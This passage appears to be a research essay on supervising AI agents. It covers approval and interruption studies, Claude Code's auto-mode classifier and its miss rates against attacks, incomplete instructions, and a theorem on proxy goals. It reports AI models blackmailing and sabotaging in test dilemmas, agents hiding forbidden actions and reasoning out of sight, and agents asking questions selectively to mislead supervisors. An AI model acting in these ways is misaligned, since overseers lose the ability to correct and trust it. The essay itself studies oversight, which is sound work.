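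People who stop approving every step may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

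Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing and has little need to interrupt it. But Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

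An interruption doesn't prove that the user was monitoring the agent closely. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in another 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can see that an agent is stuck without reading its work.

Evidence from experienced developers also casts doubt on how much they monitor agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, and mostly skimmed when they did. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched because they had divided their work into small tasks, which left little to see.

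By contrast, 57% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky command. People may therefore be watching mainly to check that the agent is doing what they want, and much less for danger. This would fit the high rejection rate for plans and Anthropic's finding that people make about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions.

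The agent also sometimes stops on its own. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Counting questions also misses cases where Claude should have asked and didn't.

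### Automated approval as the default

Anthropic responded to its approval study by having software make most of these decisions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans ran in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user's permission rules apply before the classifier, except for any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier can assess cases that nobody anticipated, but supervisors can't predict its decisions by reading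 a rule, as they could with a path-dependent policy.

The case for this default is that the check catches far more than tired people do. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't an experiment, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

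Auto mode also saves attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An organizer could use that time to ring the college or read the contract properly.

The programmer Simon Willison points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets the other 11% run. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The classifier also checks only for danger, while supervisors care about other things too. If the workshop agent books a dull hotel at a fair price, the classifier won't flag the booking, and only the organizer can object to it.

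### What people lose when they stop deciding

The strongest objection to automated approval is that people who no longer make the decisions may lose the knowledge they need to intervene. Researchers studied a related problem, automation complacency, long before language models existed. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes it as generally expecting the technology to work without knowing whether it will. Complacency is partly inattention. According to research summarized in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), people look less at whatever they have automated.

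In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point, that "oversight degrades the overseer", and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people supervise a programming agent. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent flaw that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent flaws. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or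 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people supervising an agent checked something beyond what the task required, but many of these checks couldn't have revealed the flaw in the agent's work. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal the error. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

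People need to understand the work to know what to test. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's concern. Practice in using agents may not make up for knowing less about the task.

A visible failure made people more alert, but the effect may have been brief. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

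There is less evidence that using agents makes people lose knowledge they already have. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they struggled to change something as small as a font size in code an agent had written. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried that their understanding of their own code was eroding. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used programming agents completed more of the initial task but understood the code less well. None of these studies followed people for years or compared people who approve commands themselves with those who let software approve them.

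The objection may also apply less to automated approval than to other kinds of delegation. Clicking "approve" 50 times doesn't seem to have taught the testers much about dangerous commands. People probably keep their knowledge by planning the work, examining the results and sometimes doing it themselves. The organizer loses little if a program checks her agent's commands, but if she stops comparing venues, in a few years she may not recognize a bad price.

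It would make sense, then, to ask people fewer questions and to choose those that need their knowledge. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But fewer questions may not be enough, since the people in Yan's second group saw only 10 prompts and still approved nearly half of the overreach. Giving people something concrete to examine may also help. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review, although they may just be more careful.

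Supervisors may also improve if they find out what they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent flaws they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice may explain part of this. A company could do something similar by occasionally planting a harmless mistake in an agent's work and then telling the supervisor whether she caught it.

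## What explicit instructions cannot cover

An organizer who caught every departure from her instructions would still sometimes get a workshop she didn't want, because they leave out some of her wishes. She could add the speakers' diets and the name of the porter who has the key, and the file would still have gaps. Writers in several fields have offered explanations, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Exceptions are too numerous to list, and people can't put some of their knowledge into words. Plans leave many decisions to be made as they are carried out. Agreements have gaps, some of them deliberate. When an agent pursues a measurable goal hard enough, the result can stop matching what the person wanted.

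### Exceptions nobody can list

The instruction "Book the college if it has a room for 40 on our dates and the price fits the budget" doesn't cover a broken lift when a guest uses a wheelchair. The organizer can add an exception for lifts, but she would then need others for building work next door and a strike in the kitchen. The exceptions have exceptions too, since a broken lift doesn't matter if the room is on the ground floor.

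McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. It affected his advice taker, which was supposed to deduce what to do from sentences like the organizer's. He illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. Someone who won't accept the puzzle objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's author could add that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considers that cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told so.

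McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the obstacles it can infer from its facts are the only ones. If its facts don't imply a leak, it concludes that the boat will float, and it withdraws that conclusion if a leak is added to its facts. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. He calls these conclusions conjectures. A program might act on them at once or, more cautiously, look for more facts first.

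This saves the organizer from having to rule out sea monsters. But it doesn't determine whether the agent should ring the college about the lift, which depends on how likely a breakdown is and how much harm it would do. A language-model agent that books the room without checking makes the same kind of conjecture, usually without writing it down.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve, and a formula relates that curve to the speed and the angle of the lean. Most cyclists have never heard of the formula, and someone who learns it can still fall off.

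The organizer can tell within a few lines whether an invitation is warm without gushing. If the agent asked her for rules, she might suggest short sentences, first names and no exclamation marks, but an invitation that followed all of these could still be chilly. A longer list wouldn't help much, because she doesn't know what to add.

Polanyi's point limits what she can tell the agent, but she can still give it three old invitations she liked, and it may learn from them what she can't put into words. As with "somewhere with a bit of character", a language model will probably make a decent attempt without any rule. It is more likely to go wrong where her taste is unusual.

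### What a plan leaves open

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system inferred each user's plan from the state of the machine, such as which buttons they had pressed. It had no access to their puzzled conversation, so it sometimes gave instructions for a step they weren't on. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but don't determine it. A canoeist may plan to run the rapids by keeping left and passing between two rocks. The plan helps her get into a good position, but once in the water she relies on her skill in responding to the current.

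A workshop has a coffee break scheduled for eleven. At five to eleven the discussion has finally become interesting, and the speaker from Oslo has to leave at half past twelve. A good chair would check the program for something to shorten, perhaps lunch. A rule for this case would have to mention interesting discussions, and somebody would still have to decide whether this discussion was interesting.

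A script that mails a reminder every Monday can follow its plan literally because its developer has arranged things so that little else matters. Nobody can arrange this for an agent that deals with guests and hotels, so it will sometimes have to depart from its plan. The organizer can help by writing down what each part of the event program is for, so that the agent can use that purpose to decide what to do instead.

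### Contracts with gaps

Directing an agent is much like hiring a worker. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies what economists and lawyers know about contracts to AI agents. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never manage to write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

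They list several reasons for such gaps, most of which have a counterpart in the workshop.

| Why a contract has a gap | In the organizer's instructions |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | A guest wants to bring a baby |
| Writing the term would cost more than it is worth | Which of two similar bus companies to use |
| Nobody could verify whether the worker had complied | "Make the speakers feel welcome" |
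| The parties will know more later | How many bedrooms to book before the guests reply |
| A third party will settle any dispute | Whether to refund a late expense claim |

The last two gaps are deliberate. If the organizer had fixed the number of bedrooms before anyone replied, the instructions would have been more complete, but the workshop would probably have been worse.

People cope with gaps in their instructions because a contract implies more than it states. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from earlier work in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path and its reward depends only on boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms walks around it. She knows that a court or an employer would read a duty of care into the agreement, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if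 she broke the vase. She also knows that nobody could expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out.

A language-model agent has an advantage over that robot because its training text contains plenty about vases. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that developers could build a community's norms into a machine once and for all. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred and that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent needs a way to consult the norms around it. It also matters who bears the consequences. If the workshop agent gets a discount by telling the college that the guests are students, the organizer can't go back to the college next year.

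### When a measure takes the place of the goal

Clear instructions can also cause harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program circled the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Economists find the same problem in pay. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may put less effort into creative teaching, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, deliberately weakening the incentive to raise test scores.

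Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about goals that omit some of what a person values. They make these assumptions:

1. A state of the world *s* has *L* attributes. The person's utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and increases with each of them.
2. Resources are limited. Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* is continuous and increases with each attribute. At the limit, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
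3. The agent's goal depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. It is continuous, increases with each of those *J* attributes, and never changes.
4. The agent eventually pushes this goal as high as it will go.
5. For every utility level *u*, the possible states with *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.

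Under these assumptions, for any level *u*, however low, the person's utility eventually drops to *u* or below if any one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of this kind and every method of pursuing it. The fifth assumption is also necessary, because without it the agent could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

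The proof starts from the possible state, among those acceptable to the person, where the agent's goal has its highest value. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the agent can raise the value further by taking a little more from the missing attribute. The goal's highest value therefore lies outside the acceptable states, and an agent that keeps increasing the value must end up there.

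Suppose the organizer tells her agent to get attendance as high as possible and forgets to mention the guests' goodwill. Let *A* and *G* be scores for attendance and goodwill, with *A* + *G* ≤ 4, and let her utility be

*U* = 20 − 16 × 2⁻ᴬ − 16 × 2⁻ᴳ

Attendance and goodwill both matter to her, but each extra point of either matters half as much as the one before. The agent starts with few acceptances and plenty of goodwill. Each round of reminders raises attendance by one point and lowers goodwill by one.

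| Rounds of reminders | Attendance | Goodwill | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −12.5 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | −44 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 | −236 |

The agent's own measure improves in every row. The organizer also benefits for the first two rounds, so early results would give her no reason to doubt the goal. Her final outcome depends on how far goodwill can fall. If goodwill can't go below 1, the agent stops with her utility at 10, which is higher than at the start. If it can fall to −4, her utility ends at −236. The theorem therefore concerns goals that omit something that can fall a long way, and doesn't imply that every incomplete goal is harmful.

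Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is milder than their theorem. A designer of a content recommender values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. A score of 5 on each gives a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of the first two scores gets about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because, under this constraint, a score below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, so the system has no reason to push diversity below zero.

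Naming every attribute doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which its goal can still be partly or fully catastrophic. An organizer who mentioned goodwill but gave it the wrong weight could still have trouble. These results show that such goals can exist, but not that developers are likely to produce one.

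### What changes if she can correct the agent

The assumption that the goal never changes does not hold for a correctable agent. If the organizer can also switch the agent off, the agent may never fully maximize its goal. She could stop the reminders after the second round and keep her utility of 12.

Correction alone guarantees very little, however. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can replace the agent's goal or switch the agent off at regular intervals. In the worst case, the agent destroys a lot of goodwill between two checks to raise attendance slightly. The only safe plan is to switch such an agent off immediately, which gains nothing.

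The result is better with an efficient agent, which lowers an attribute left out of its goal only as far as the goal requires. The person should then give the agent the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from a little more of an attribute relative to the resources it uses. At the start of the workshop example, sensitivity is about 11.1 for attendance and 0.7 for goodwill, so attendance is the right goal. After two rounds both are about 2.8, and the person should stop. If she updates the goal often enough, each small step improves her situation until the sensitivities are equal.

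This is a good argument for supervision during a task, but it depends on conditions that supervisors often can't meet. In the model, the person sees every attribute at every check, including those she left out of the goal. But the organizer sees acceptances arriving and may hear about the annoyance only months later. The agent must also work slowly enough for her to react. If it could send four rounds of reminders while she was at lunch, her utility would return to 3. The agent also must not interfere with her ability to change its goal.

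Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves everything outside its goal exactly as it was. Goodwill would stay at 4, but the agent couldn't send any reminders, because each one reduces goodwill. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

### More rules

Adding a rule is the obvious response to a gap in the instructions, and it often fixes the case that just went wrong. A rule about lifts, for example, prevents the next mistake with a lift. But models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows, and no list can cover all of McCarthy's exceptions. More rules also don't help with the tone of the invitations if the organizer can't say what the tone should be.

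Explicit instructions help more than one might expect with a measurable goal, provided they set limits. In the example, "Send at most two reminders" keeps the organizer's utility at 12, even though it doesn't mention goodwill or require anyone to measure it. It limits how far goodwill can fall, which removes a condition the unlimited loss depends on. An agent that is still trying to raise attendance may start telephoning instead, so the organizer would do better to change the goal as well, from as many guests as possible to 40 guests. Like the fixed salary for teachers, this reduces the pressure to increase what she can measure.

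### Principles with reasons

A principle covers cases its author never considered. If an event organizer tells an agent to "treat the speakers as people we hope to invite again", the agent can apply this to reminders, phone calls and late refunds. Knowing the reason for a rule also helps an agent recognize exceptions. If it is limited to two reminders and knows the limit is there to avoid annoying people, it can send a third message when the venue changes.

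The drawback is that the agent has to judge what the principle requires. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether training could make a model better at this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in fictional dilemmas where doing so could achieve its assigned goal.

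| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action made little difference when the examples didn't include good reasons for it. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in them only advises a person who faces the dilemma. They also gave the best overall result on an automated audit of a wider range of misbehavior. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training,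 it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer training.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training.

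The subject of the examples doesn't explain the result by itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that step misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. Most of the improvement seems to have come from carefully reasoned answers. The experiments compare kinds of training example, so they don't test whether an organizer should write rules or principles in her instruction file. They measure serious misconduct in invented scenarios, mostly with models from 2025. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the method would stop a model from exploiting flaws in its rewards, the danger closest to the theorem.

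Training on reasons may help because examples alone don't determine which principle a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them examples. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. "Anna Berg (Oslo)" posed the same problem on a smaller scale, because more than one procedure fit it.

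By December, the head of a neighboring team was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes experience at Anthropic, which by then included agents that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It covers much more than one family of dilemmas but doesn't measure any single method.

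The two accounts are compatible. The training Kutasov and colleagues tried first generalized poorly, reducing misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is the kind of narrowness Lindsey describes. Some training generalizes well, but developers have to find it by experiment.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) suggests that the search for training methods to reduce a failure can go quickly when the failure is easy to measure. In the study, AI agents looked for methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight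 hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, and there is no public test for whether an agent has booked a dull hotel.

### Learning from what people choose

An organizer who can't describe a good invitation can still choose between two. A common method shows people pairs of results and fits a score that predicts their choices. If the scores of two invitations differ by *d*, the predicted probability that she prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). If she prefers the same one three times out of four, their scores differ by about 1.1. The agent can then aim for a high score without anyone defining warmth, so this is probably the best of the replies to Polanyi.

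But the score can reflect only what her choices reveal. If she compares invitations by reading them, she won't penalize one that promises a vegetarian lunch the college can't provide. The learned score then also omits something she values, and the theorem may apply to it as well as to attendance. Choices also reflect circumstances. If she books cheap hotels for three years because she has no money, an agent may conclude that she likes them. The office assistants at the University of Southern California showed that a record of ordinary days reveals little about rare, serious mistakes.

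Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest using broader feedback. They compare this to selling a firm to its manager, who then cares about everything that affects its value. A program that labels photographs for a social network might learn from the network's growth, its recruitment and its bad publicity, as well as from whether the labels are correct. The workshop agent could likewise learn from whether speakers come back the next year. Its score would then reflect goodwill, though the feedback would arrive a year late and a speaker may stay away for reasons unrelated to reminders.

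### Leaving gaps and asking

Parties to a contract often leave a term open because they expect to know more by the time they need it. An organizer can likewise leave instructions open if her agent asks her when the stakes and its uncertainty justify a question. She can then judge each exception once she knows the facts, instead of listing them all in advance. Asking also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that people should update an agent's goal as the work changes what matters most.

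Asking the user for clarification fails when the agent doesn't notice a gap in its instructions, and agents in recent tests seldom asked about constraints that nobody had mentioned. Questions can also come too late. Economists note that an existing contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one, and a question about an event venue is much less useful after the agent has paid the deposit.

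An agent that asks more questions may not ask better ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an agent's willingness to ask could show that its goals match its supervisor's. They warn that an agent which planned around its supervisor could ask often where it expected agreement and stay silent where it didn't. That scenario is speculative, but a careless agent could produce the same pattern by asking about fonts and not about contracts.

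### The case for explicit rules

Despite these limits, for some decisions the organizer should write a crude rule rather than give the agent a few principles and trust its judgement, because other people can see the rule. Suppose 12 speakers claim travel expenses. If the rule is to refund second-class rail fares, the speakers know what they will get back before they buy a ticket. Staff can argue about the rule at a meeting, and an auditor can check every claim against it. A speaker who is refused a refund for a taxi can see why and object to the rule itself.

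If the agent instead follows the principle "be generous but careful with public money", it may treat the speaker with a heavy suitcase more sensibly. It may also treat two similar claims differently because one came with a more persuasive email. People can read and debate the principle as easily as the rule, but they can't inspect in advance how the agent will apply it.

The agent's explanations only partly make up for this, because they may leave out what led to the decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers are therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. An auditor at an institute has no such tools and needs something she can compare with a receipt.

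A written rule can still be bad, and people who agree on its wording may not foresee its effects. The rescue rule, for example, allowed an agent to comply by postponing the emergency. But when a written rule produces a bad result, people can trace the result to the rule's wording and change it.

As in contracts, the organizer could keep that advantage by naming a third party to decide the cases the rule handles badly. The agent could refund rail fares by the rule and send the director the taxi claim from the person with a broken ankle. If the director approves three such claims, the organizer can add a line about injuries to the file.
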